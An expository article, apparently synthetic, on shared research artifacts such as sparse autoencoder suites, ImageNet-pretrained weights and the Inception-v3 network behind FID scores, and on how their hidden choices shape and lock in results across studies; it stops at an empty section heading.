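# Model zoos, reference genomes and shared physics data as precedents for releasing AI research artifacts

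## What gets shared, and how one copy becomes the standard

A research artifact is an object that other researchers use directly instead of making their own, such as the trained numbers inside a neural network, an assembled genome, or a processed set of records from a particle collider. AI researchers publish such artifacts more and more often, but other fields started long before them. Computer vision has had model zoos (public collections of trained networks in a common format) for more than a decade, geneticists compare new genomes with a reference sequence, and particle physicists share both collision data and the functions they have fitted to it. In all three fields, using a common artifact made results comparable, but any flaw or odd choice in the artifact also affected everybody's results.

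*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a recent AI release of this kind, consists of 544 sparse autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that help researchers see what a language model is computing. Each model gets two groups of weights, and each group has one autoencoder per layer. One group for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B contains 36 autoencoders. Each one turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a list of 65,536 and back, which in the usual design takes two matrices with a total of about 537 million numbers. The 36 together hold about 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the language model they describe, so few users would want to train them for themselves.

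Users of the download also inherit some choices. Six of the seven models are base models, which have had only pretraining (training on a very large general dataset). The autoencoders for the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, were fitted to a version that had also been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller task) to follow instructions. So a researcher who wants to study how the 8-billion-parameter model behaves in a chat has to use autoencoders fitted to a model that had not yet learned to chat, though they may well be adequate for this.

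### Weights, autoencoders and reward models

Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The "final" model is just the checkpoint saved when someone decided to stop training.

A seed is the number that sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed and nothing else gives a different network, often about as good overall but different in its details. (MultiBERTs, a collection of language models that differ only in their seeds, lets researchers measure how different.)

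A sparse autoencoder works on a model's activations. For each word or piece of a word that a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers $x$. These are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated things. The autoencoder's encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

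$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the weights, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, or latent, and users refer to it by its index number. The hope is that each latent matches one recognisable pattern, such as text about a particular city. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the training loss in a common form:

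$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rebuilt activation drifts from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for each unit of latent activity. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input using thousands of latents at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's autoencoder suite for its Gemma 3 models, forces sparsity by penalising the number of active latents instead of their total size. *Qwen-Scope* keeps the 50 or 100 largest latents and discards the rest. Anyone who uses either suite adopts its designers' definition of sparsity.

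A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Its training data are usually choices: a person or an AI judge sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

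Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of 3.2 means little outside the reward model that produced it.

### Data, recipe and fitted object

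Researchers can publish raw data, a recipe or a fitted object, and it matters a good deal which.

For an autoencoder, the raw data would be the text that its makers ran through the language model, or the resulting activations. Users can check the data for errors and gaps and fit a completely different model to it, but they have to do the fitting themselves.

A recipe is the data, code and settings used to train a model. Users can inspect each choice, change one, and retrain the model to see whether a finding still holds. A recipe is the most informative thing to have, but it also takes the most compute to use, since each rerun is a full training run. Even a faithful rerun may produce a different model, because a new seed is enough to change it.

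A fitted object is the final product, such as a model's weights. A user can immediately try it on new inputs, fine-tune it, and compare results with another lab, knowing that both used identical weights. But the user generally can't work backwards from the weights to how they were made. The weights don't come with a list of the texts that shaped them, and the user can't tell from them what a different model width or random seed would have produced. A hidden assumption is a choice built into an artifact that its users did not make and do not see.

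Publishing a paper does not by itself share the artifacts it describes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced autoencoders for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and reported how well they reconstruct activations. It promised in a footnote to release the code and weights "in the coming months". Readers could not run the autoencoders until those were released.

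A user who has the weights may still need instructions for preparing the inputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dozens of released autoencoders and had to prepare the inputs differently for different suites. Google's suite and Llama Scope only needed the testers to leave out the markers for the start, end and padding of a text. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the testers had to subtract the mean, rescale the vector and subtract the decoder's offset before encoding. For *Qwen-Scope*, they tried three cut-offs for discarding abnormally large activations. If a user skips such a step, the encoder returns the wrong latents without an error message.

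### Why users converge on one artifact

The first reason to reuse a shared autoencoder suite is cost. McDougall and colleagues describe good suites as expensive to train compared with simpler ways of studying a model's internals. A small group that wants to answer a question about a language model, and has no special interest in autoencoders, will use an existing one.

Once a few groups have published results on the same suite of models, a newcomer who uses that suite can compare results directly with theirs. Anyone who trains a private suite instead has to explain to reviewers why the numbers differ.

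Once an artifact is shared, people build on it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts autoencoder suites along with interactive demos, and its page for Google's newer suite links to a tutorial notebook and the weights. A description of a latent belongs to one index number in one autoencoder. In another autoencoder for the same model, that index points to an unrelated direction, so the description doesn't carry over. Similarly, a position in the human reference genome is an address only in that sequence. Each new label therefore makes the labelled autoencoder more useful without improving the others.

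By this stage, a group that switches to another artifact has to rerun its baselines, redo its labels and rewrite some code, and it can no longer compare its new results with those in its older papers. Lock-in means continuing to use an artifact for reasons like these even though a better one exists.

Economists would call this increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how people choose between technologies that improve with adoption. Small chance events can decide which technology wins. The winner need not be the most efficient, and people cannot predict it from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand. Standard taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

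A toy example with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Suppose researchers arrive one at a time and choose between artifacts A and B. Half have projects that suit A and half have projects that suit B, and a good fit is worth five points. Each existing user of an artifact adds one point, through labels, code and comparable results. At first everyone takes the artifact that fits. The lead shifts with the order of arrival until, by chance, one artifact is more than five users ahead. From then on every newcomer picks the leader, even if their project suits the other one. If A is 30 users ahead when someone improves B by ten points for everybody, a newcomer whose project suits B still chooses A, because B's fifteen points for fit and improvement are fewer than the 30 points from A's extra users.

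AI artifacts may lock in less firmly than this, because the people in the toy example pick one option each, whereas weights are often free to download and a lab can run the same analysis on two suites if it has the computing time. Competing artifacts do coexist. For example, Neuronpedia lists Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* beside autoencoders for Qwen models by the independent contributors Adam Karvonen and David Chanin. So AI artifacts tend to converge on a standard but don't always do so, and how far they have converged needs to be assessed separately for each kind of artifact.

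### How a shared error survives averaging

Suppose $n$ studies estimate the same quantity, and spread themselves evenly over $m$ artifacts. Study $i$, using artifact $j$, reports

$$y_{ij} = \theta + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\theta$ is the answer that the studies are after, the one that would hold on average across all the artifacts that might have served. The term $a_j$ is the amount by which artifact $j$ pushes results up or down, and $e_{ij}$ is everything particular to one study. Take all these deviations to be independent, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. In the average of all the results there are $m$ separate artifact deviations and $n$ separate study deviations, so

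$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

More studies shrink the second term and leave the first alone. That first term is the shared error, and only more artifacts reduce it.

Suppose the artifact deviations have a standard deviation of 2, the study deviations have a standard deviation of 4, and there are 16 studies. If all 16 use the same artifact, the variance of their mean is 4/1 + 16/16 = 5, so its standard error is 2.24. But researchers would estimate a standard error of only 4/√16 = 1.0 from the results, because the artifact shifts all 16 by the same amount and so doesn't add to their scatter, which has a standard deviation of 4.

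| Artifacts used by 16 studies | True standard error | Standard error that the scatter suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

When every study uses the same artifact, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the right answer only about 62% of the time, assuming the deviations follow a normal distribution. With more studies of that artifact, the interval contains the right answer even less often. At 1,600 studies, the standard error estimated from the scatter is 0.1, while the true standard error is still 2.0. Four studies that each use a different artifact have a standard error of 2.24, the same as sixteen studies of one artifact.

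The same term explains much of the appeal of sharing. If two methods run on the same artifact, $a_j$ appears in both results and cancels when they are subtracted. With the numbers above, the difference between two single studies has a standard deviation of 5.66 on a shared artifact and 6.32 on separate ones. The term cancels only if the artifact shifts both results equally. An artifact that suits one method better will favour it in every study that uses that artifact.

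If the claim is only about the artifact itself, such as what this particular reward model prefers, then $a_j$ is part of the answer rather than an error. The formula also holds only if the artifacts are independent, which they are not if they all come from one recipe with different seeds. Any error from the recipe is then shared by every artifact and adds a term $\sigma_r^2$ that neither $m$ nor $n$ reduces, because averaging over seeds reduces only the error from randomness in training.

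In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains with a thought experiment. Suppose people do equally well at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws some nouns and some verbs at random, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another draws different words and finds an advantage for verbs. Both findings will replicate with new participants because the words stay the same, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

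Ball and colleagues then showed the same thing with GPT-4. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 items, and it was right 48.2% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. With 500 trials for each wording, the conventional margin of error on the first figure is about 4 points. That margin accounts for the choice of lists but not the choice of wording, so it is a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

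This matters more when the stimuli (or artifacts) vary more. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the false positive rate could, in extreme cases, be at least ten times the intended rate. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments with moderate variation between stimuli. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, a model that allowed for that variation gave standardised effects 17% smaller than the usual analysis did. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, they were 67% smaller. The overstatement disappears if every participant sees a different set of stimuli (the bottom row of the table above).

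In memory research, an effect used to support a theory may depend on a single list of words. The theory that memories decay unless people rehearse them predicts that words which take longer to say are harder to remember, even when they have the same number of letters and syllables. Alan Baddeley and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 1975 with one list of words. *Word length vs. lexical factors* (Guitard, Neath and Surprenant, 2025) reports that no other list has ever produced the effect. In an earlier paper, Neath and others ran four experiments that differed only in the words. The 1975 list produced the effect again, but three other lists did not. Repeating the experiment with the 1975 list could keep confirming the theory indefinitely, which is why *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new stimuli as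 well as new people.

AI researchers may also have been misled by relying on one shared model. Early work on the insides of neural networks relied heavily on the image classifier InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to be full of neurons that each responded to unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of room, and this was a leading reason to train sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the mixing in InceptionV1 came mostly from faults in its architecture and that weak tools made it look worse. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The essay is informal and Cammarata calls its thesis a working hypothesis, so this is not yet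 a proven shared error. But it took a different network to raise the question, which further studies of InceptionV1 alone could hardly have done.

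## ImageNet-pretrained weights in computer vision

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Most researchers use a subset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet became famous through a yearly competition, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Researchers soon found that the weights of networks trained on ImageNet were also useful for other tasks, from recognising skin cancer to sorting flowers. For most of the following decade, these weights were the usual starting point for work on images.

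### How the Caffe Model Zoo packaged weights

The model zoo for Caffe, a neural network library that Yangqing Jia created at Berkeley, dates from 2014. BAIR (formerly BVLC), the Berkeley lab that maintained Caffe, supplied four models: a copy of AlexNet, a variant called CaffeNet, a copy of Google's GoogLeNet and an object detector called R-CNN. Users posted many more on a public wiki.

Each model in Caffe's *model zoo* was a folder with a fixed layout. It contained files describing the network's layers and training settings, plus a readme that listed the Caffe version, the training data and, optionally, the web address and SHA-1 hash of the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The download script recomputed the hash and compared it with the one in the readme. Contributors could therefore keep weights on any server,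 including Dropbox, and two labs could confirm that they had identical copies.

Developers also used the readme to disclose where a copy differed from the published model. BVLC's AlexNet was trained without the original's step of varying the lighting of the images. Some of its biases started at 0.1 instead of 1, because with 1 the loss stayed flat. The released weights came from step 360,000 of the training run, although validation accuracy had peaked at step 358,000. Their accuracy was only slightly below the peak (57.1% against 57.3%). Still, anyone who had read only the AlexNet paper would have had a slightly wrong idea of the model they were using.

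An early readme limited these weights to non-commercial use. BAIR later released all its bundled models for unrestricted use, reasoning that the weights contain none of the ImageNet photographs, some of which may be under copyright. Berkeley makes no promises about which uses are allowed if a copyright holder disagrees.

BVLC called the wiki a "public clearinghouse" for promoting progress and reproducing research. Anyone with a GitHub account could edit it, and the quality varied. Several entries in Caffe's *Model Zoo* carry a warning that the model does not run in any current version of Caffe. Another links to a second copy of a network because the weights in the first had the wrong shape. Marcel Simon and Erik Rodner posted an AlexNet trained on ImageNet without the test images of Stanford Dogs, a set of dog photographs drawn from ImageNet. Anyone who tested the ordinary weights on Stanford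 Dogs might have been using images on which those weights had been trained.

Some of Caffe's weights outlasted the software. Its successor, Caffe2, used a new file format, so users had to convert the old files. MXNet, a rival library, still lists CaffeNet among the ImageNet weights in its Model Zoo.

### How fine-tuning became the default

The simplest way to reuse a pretrained network is to freeze its weights. A researcher runs each new image through the network and trains a simple classifier on the values in the last layer before the output, which are called fixed features. Early work relied on these features, and *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) reports that they could beat hand-designed image descriptors even on tasks very unlike ImageNet.

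In fine-tuning, the researcher instead replaces the network's last layer with one that fits the new classes, then trains the whole network. Kornblith and colleagues compared the two approaches on 192 combinations of network and dataset, and fine-tuning was more accurate in 179.

In object detection, where a program has to draw a box around each object, R-CNN made its breakthrough by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet. According to *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), later detectors were built around the same method, and people came to believe that training a detector from random weights ("from scratch") was difficult, although detectors in the 1990s had used no pretraining. Medical researchers also adopted the method, and *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) lists uses in radiology, ophthalmology, the detection of Alzheimer's disease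 and the grading of embryos for IVF.

Faster training was a large part of the appeal of pretrained weights. Kornblith and colleagues counted the training steps that one network, Inception v4, needed to get close to its best accuracy on each new dataset. It averaged 1,151 steps when starting from ImageNet weights and 19,531 from scratch, about 17 times as many.

### Choosing weights by their ImageNet score

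With many pretrained networks available, picking one with high ImageNet accuracy seemed sensible. Kornblith and colleagues tested this rule with 16 networks, with top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tried each network on 12 other datasets covering food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, each with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. They retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings instead of downloading the public weights, so that only the architecture differed.

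A gain of one percentage point is harder to get at 99% than at 50%, so they converted every accuracy $p$ to log odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.5.

Average performance across the 12 datasets correlated almost perfectly with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.99 for fixed features and 0.96 after fine-tuning). When the same architectures were trained from scratch on each new dataset, the correlation was only 0.55. These results suggest that ImageNet accuracy was nearly enough to identify the best starting weights.

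However, the public checkpoints did not follow the rule. With those, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to four training choices that came from Google's Inception networks and that others had copied:

- label smoothing, which asks for slightly less than full confidence in the right label
- dropout, which randomly switches off units during training
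- an extra classifier attached partway through the network
- normalisation layers without their usual learned multiplier

These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with fixed features, switching from the default choices to the best ones improved average results on other datasets about as much as switching from the worst of the 16 networks to the best.

A user who compared checkpoints by ImageNet score would therefore have had no warning of the problem. The score accurately measured how well the whole network classified ImageNet photographs, but the user wanted features for something else. The choices that made the score a poor guide to those features were hidden assumptions in the sense of the previous section. They did less harm after fine-tuning, which changes the features.

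Another limit of the 0.99 correlation is that all 12 datasets were collected from the web, like ImageNet, as Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They therefore chose six datasets collected for practical purposes and fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. The table gives their results for the networks above 70%. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

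| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The slopes are better evidence than the correlations here, because a correlation tends to shrink when the networks compared have similar scores, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. On four of the six tasks, ten extra points on ImageNet corresponded to half a point or less on the task.

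The satellite images left little room for improvement, since every network above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% of them right. The eye images left more room. Stronger random changes to the colour and geometry of the training images raised the score by 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1, which better architectures had failed to do. Fang and colleagues also reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, one of the 12 web datasets, so their training method does not explain the difference. They suspect that distance from ImageNet does. Their six datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 were, by a measure that itself relies on a pretrained Inception network.

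*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) had already found much the same for chest X-rays. Across 16 networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and X-ray performance was 0.06 with pretrained weights and 0.08 without. The first figure is weak evidence on its own, because the pretrained networks all scored within 0.013 of each other and the margin of error on each score was about as large. Without pretraining, the scores varied much more, from 0.814 to 0.866, and ImageNet accuracy still did not predict them. Several of the weaker architectures came from automated searches for designs that do well on ImageNet, and Ke and colleagues suggest that these searches overfitted to ImageNet.

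### When pretraining helps

Kaiming He and colleagues tested whether ImageNet weights improve object detection by training the Mask R-CNN detector with and without them on COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training photographs and boxes marking the objects. After a typical schedule of 180,000 steps, the detector trained from scratch reached an average precision of 36.8 (a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing the boxes), against 40.3 with ImageNet weights. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 from scratch and 41.1 with ImageNet weights. The pretrained weights had saved time without improving the end result. People had tuned the typical schedule for pretrained networks, so it made training from scratch look worse than it was.

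Another inherited habit had the same effect. Normalisation layers need statistics from many images at once, but detectors use large images, and few fit in memory together. Researchers who fine-tuned got around this by keeping the statistics from ImageNet, which aren't available when training from scratch. Kaiming He and colleagues had to use a different kind of normalisation to make the comparison fair.

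They then cut the amount of training data:

| COCO training images | Average precision with ImageNet weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

On COCO, pretraining becomes valuable once the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. That threshold does not carry over to other data. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, even models trained on 15,000 images scored higher with ImageNet weights (82.7) than without them (77.6). Kaiming He and colleagues suspect the reason is that PASCAL VOC photographs show about two objects each, compared with seven in COCO, and cover 20 object categories instead of 80.

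A small dataset does not guarantee that ImageNet weights will help. On Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training images, Kornblith and colleagues got 93.3% accuracy from Inception v4 with ImageNet weights and 92.7% from scratch. On a set of 6,667 aircraft photographs, they got 89.0% and 88.8%. The gains were probably small because ImageNet's classes are too broad. Stanford Cars has 196 classes for particular makes, models and years. ImageNet has more car photographs but puts them into only ten classes, such as "sports car", so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning to tell two similar sports cars apart.

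Medical images also differ from ImageNet in that the signs of disease are often tiny and there are few classes. Raghu and colleagues trained networks on about 250,000 retinal photographs to find patients with diabetic eye disease who needed a specialist. They measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient who needs referral above a random one who does not. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network about one-twentieth the size scored 95.8% with or without them.

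With only 5,000 photographs, the benefit of pretraining for ResNet-50 grew to 2.4 points, but with so little data, some of the gain may not come from what the network learned about images. Raghu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained ones, which kept the scale of the weights but none of the features the network had learned. With 10,000 photographs, ordinary random weights gave 93.3%, the rescaled random weights 94.4% and the ImageNet weights 94.8%, so scale alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain.

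Raghu and colleagues concluded that ImageNet weights offer little for medical images. Ke and colleagues tested more networks and concluded the opposite. On 224,316 chest X-rays, ImageNet weights raised AUC by about 0.016 on average and helped 12 of the 16 networks. The four they did not help included ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the two standard networks that Raghu and colleagues had used. The earlier finding therefore replicated for those two but did not hold for pretrained networks in general. This is the problem of too few artifacts described in the previous section. The artifacts here are networks, so more X-rays would not have solved it. It is still unclear which networks benefit. The smallest ones gained most in Ke and colleagues' tests (0.040 for MobileNetV2), but the small networks that Raghu and colleagues designed hardly gained at all on the retina task.

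### Texture and shape

Pretrained weights also carry biases learned from the training images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They used an algorithm called style transfer to repaint a photograph of one object, such as a cat, with the surface of another, such as elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures, from 16 categories, to people and to four ImageNet-trained networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

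To test whether the architecture caused the reliance on texture, Geirhos et al. re-rendered all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. The same architecture could evidently learn to use either cue, and training on ordinary ImageNet photographs had led it to use texture.

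Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on both versions of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on the ordinary one. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.7%, barely above the standard network's 76.1%, but an object detector built on its weights scored 75.1 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 70.7 for one built on the standard weights.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis of texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer copies colours and parts of the outline along with the texture, and covers the background too, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

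Their own test reduced one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed images to reduce texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. But by their own measures, smoothing removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling removed more than four-fifths of the shape information. The 80% may therefore understate how much the network needs texture.

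The two groups agree that training makes a big difference. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images with a modern training recipe and 28% without it. So two sets of weights for the same architecture can respond to quite different things in an image. Anyone can download and test the standard weights, but after seven years researchers still disagree about what they respond to.

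### Preparing the inputs

Users of pretrained weights should also scale new images the way the original trainers did. The convention is to subtract each colour channel's ImageNet mean and divide by its ImageNet standard deviation. Raghu and colleagues did this for retinal images and X-rays. Ke and colleagues did it for their pretrained networks, but used the X-rays' own mean and standard deviation for the networks they trained from scratch.

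An X-ray is grey, so its red, green and blue values are identical before scaling. The usual ImageNet means for these channels are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A mid-grey pixel, with 0.5 in every channel, therefore becomes 0.07, 0.20 and 0.42. These values differ only because web photographs contain more red than blue on average, which is irrelevant to a lung X-ray, but the first layer's weights suit inputs scaled this way. As with the autoencoders in the previous section, a scaling mistake raises no error, and frozen weights just produce somewhat different features. Fine-tuning can correct for much of this.

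### The defaults in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many researchers had moved to weights trained without ImageNet labels, though no single set had become dominant. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP learned to match images with their captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion images.

Individual labs can switch to newer pretrained weights quickly. DINOv3 came out in August 2025, and in September *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* compared it with an ImageNet-trained network for controlling robots. By April 2026, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) used DINOv3 as the default for dividing images into regions, after it had beaten CLIP and SigLIP at that task by 7 to 9% on one measure. These two cases don't show how quickly the whole field is switching, and ImageNet weights remain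 in use, at least as a baseline.

People have partly returned to using pretrained networks without fine-tuning them. *DINOv3* (2025) keeps the network frozen in most of its tests and reports that strong results do not require fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues found that training choices did the most hidden damage to frozen features, so it is again worth testing these features on one's own task.

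*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained weights on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections. Frozen features from the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion weights, did worse than fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million. The best starting weights also depended on image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. At 512 by 512, it was the best choice for adults' X-rays, particularly with the ConvNeXt architecture. It brought no significant benefit for children's X-rays.

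The weights have changed, but people still tend to choose them by ImageNet accuracy, which *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) describes as the default measure of how good a network's features are. Stevens tested 46 modern checkpoints, with their weights frozen, on nine ecology tasks such as recognising plants, plankton and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. When two checkpoints both score above 75% on ImageNet, Stevens estimates that the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on ecology about 30% of the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Stevens applies a formula for Kendall's rank correlation to Spearman's. For normally distributed scores, the right figure would be about 36%. The best DINOv2 checkpoint and the best one from Apple's AIMv2 family both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but they averaged 41.7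 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks.

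## A pretrained classifier as a measuring instrument: Inception-v3 and image quality scores

Researchers also use ImageNet weights to grade pictures that other networks produce. An image generator can't be scored on accuracy, because a request for a picture of a face has no single right answer. Its developers instead check whether a large set of its pictures resembles a large set of real ones in quality and variety. Since 2017, they have usually done this by running both sets through the same frozen copy of Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and comparing the features it extracts.

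### How the score works

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as part of work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The older Inception Score used the same kind of classifier as FID but did not use the real images. It was higher when the classifier was confident about each picture and the pictures covered many classes.

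Computing FID takes four steps:

1. Run the real images through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 features in its last pooling layer, just before the layer that picks a class.
2. Generate 50,000 images and record the same features for them.
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions) to each set. This only requires the mean of each feature and the covariance matrix, which holds how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.
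4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians.

With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the real and generated images, the formula is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

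$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on that feature. A generator with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 1. Another with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 9 because its images are too much alike. A third generator produces only the values 6 and 14, equally often. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, so it scores a perfect 0 even if most real images have values near 10. *MIND* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of FID that very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance.

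To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities' faces by increasing amounts. They added noise, blurred or swirled the images, covered parts with black rectangles, or replaced some photographs with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with every kind of damage, while the Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way.

### Why everyone needs the same copy

An FID value means little unless the reader knows exactly which network produced it. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) used two public copies of Inception-v3 with different weights to score a StyleGAN2 generator (a type of GAN) trained on the FFHQ collection of face photographs. The generator scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow copy and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy. Comparing that 3.69 with another generator's TensorFlow score of 5.30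 would have shown a large improvement that did not exist. The score also depends on the number of images. The same generator scored 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each. Researchers therefore settled on the 2015 TensorFlow weights and 50,000 generated images.

This standard let authors copy older models' scores into their tables instead of rerunning the models. They also did not need to process the real photographs, because the mean and covariance of a whole dataset are about 2.1 million distinct numbers, which fit in a small file. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) still uses ImageNet statistics that came with an evaluation program from 2021.

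Studies with human judges are harder to share in this way. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) notes that the results of such studies vary with the interface, the pay and the date. Such studies also cost too much to run on the hundreds of versions a lab may try while developing a model. Heusel and colleagues, by contrast, could compute FID after every 1,000 training steps.

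Much of the criticism of FID concerns cases where the shared network's errors affect two generators' scores differently, so comparing the scores does not cancel out the errors.

### Resizing and compression

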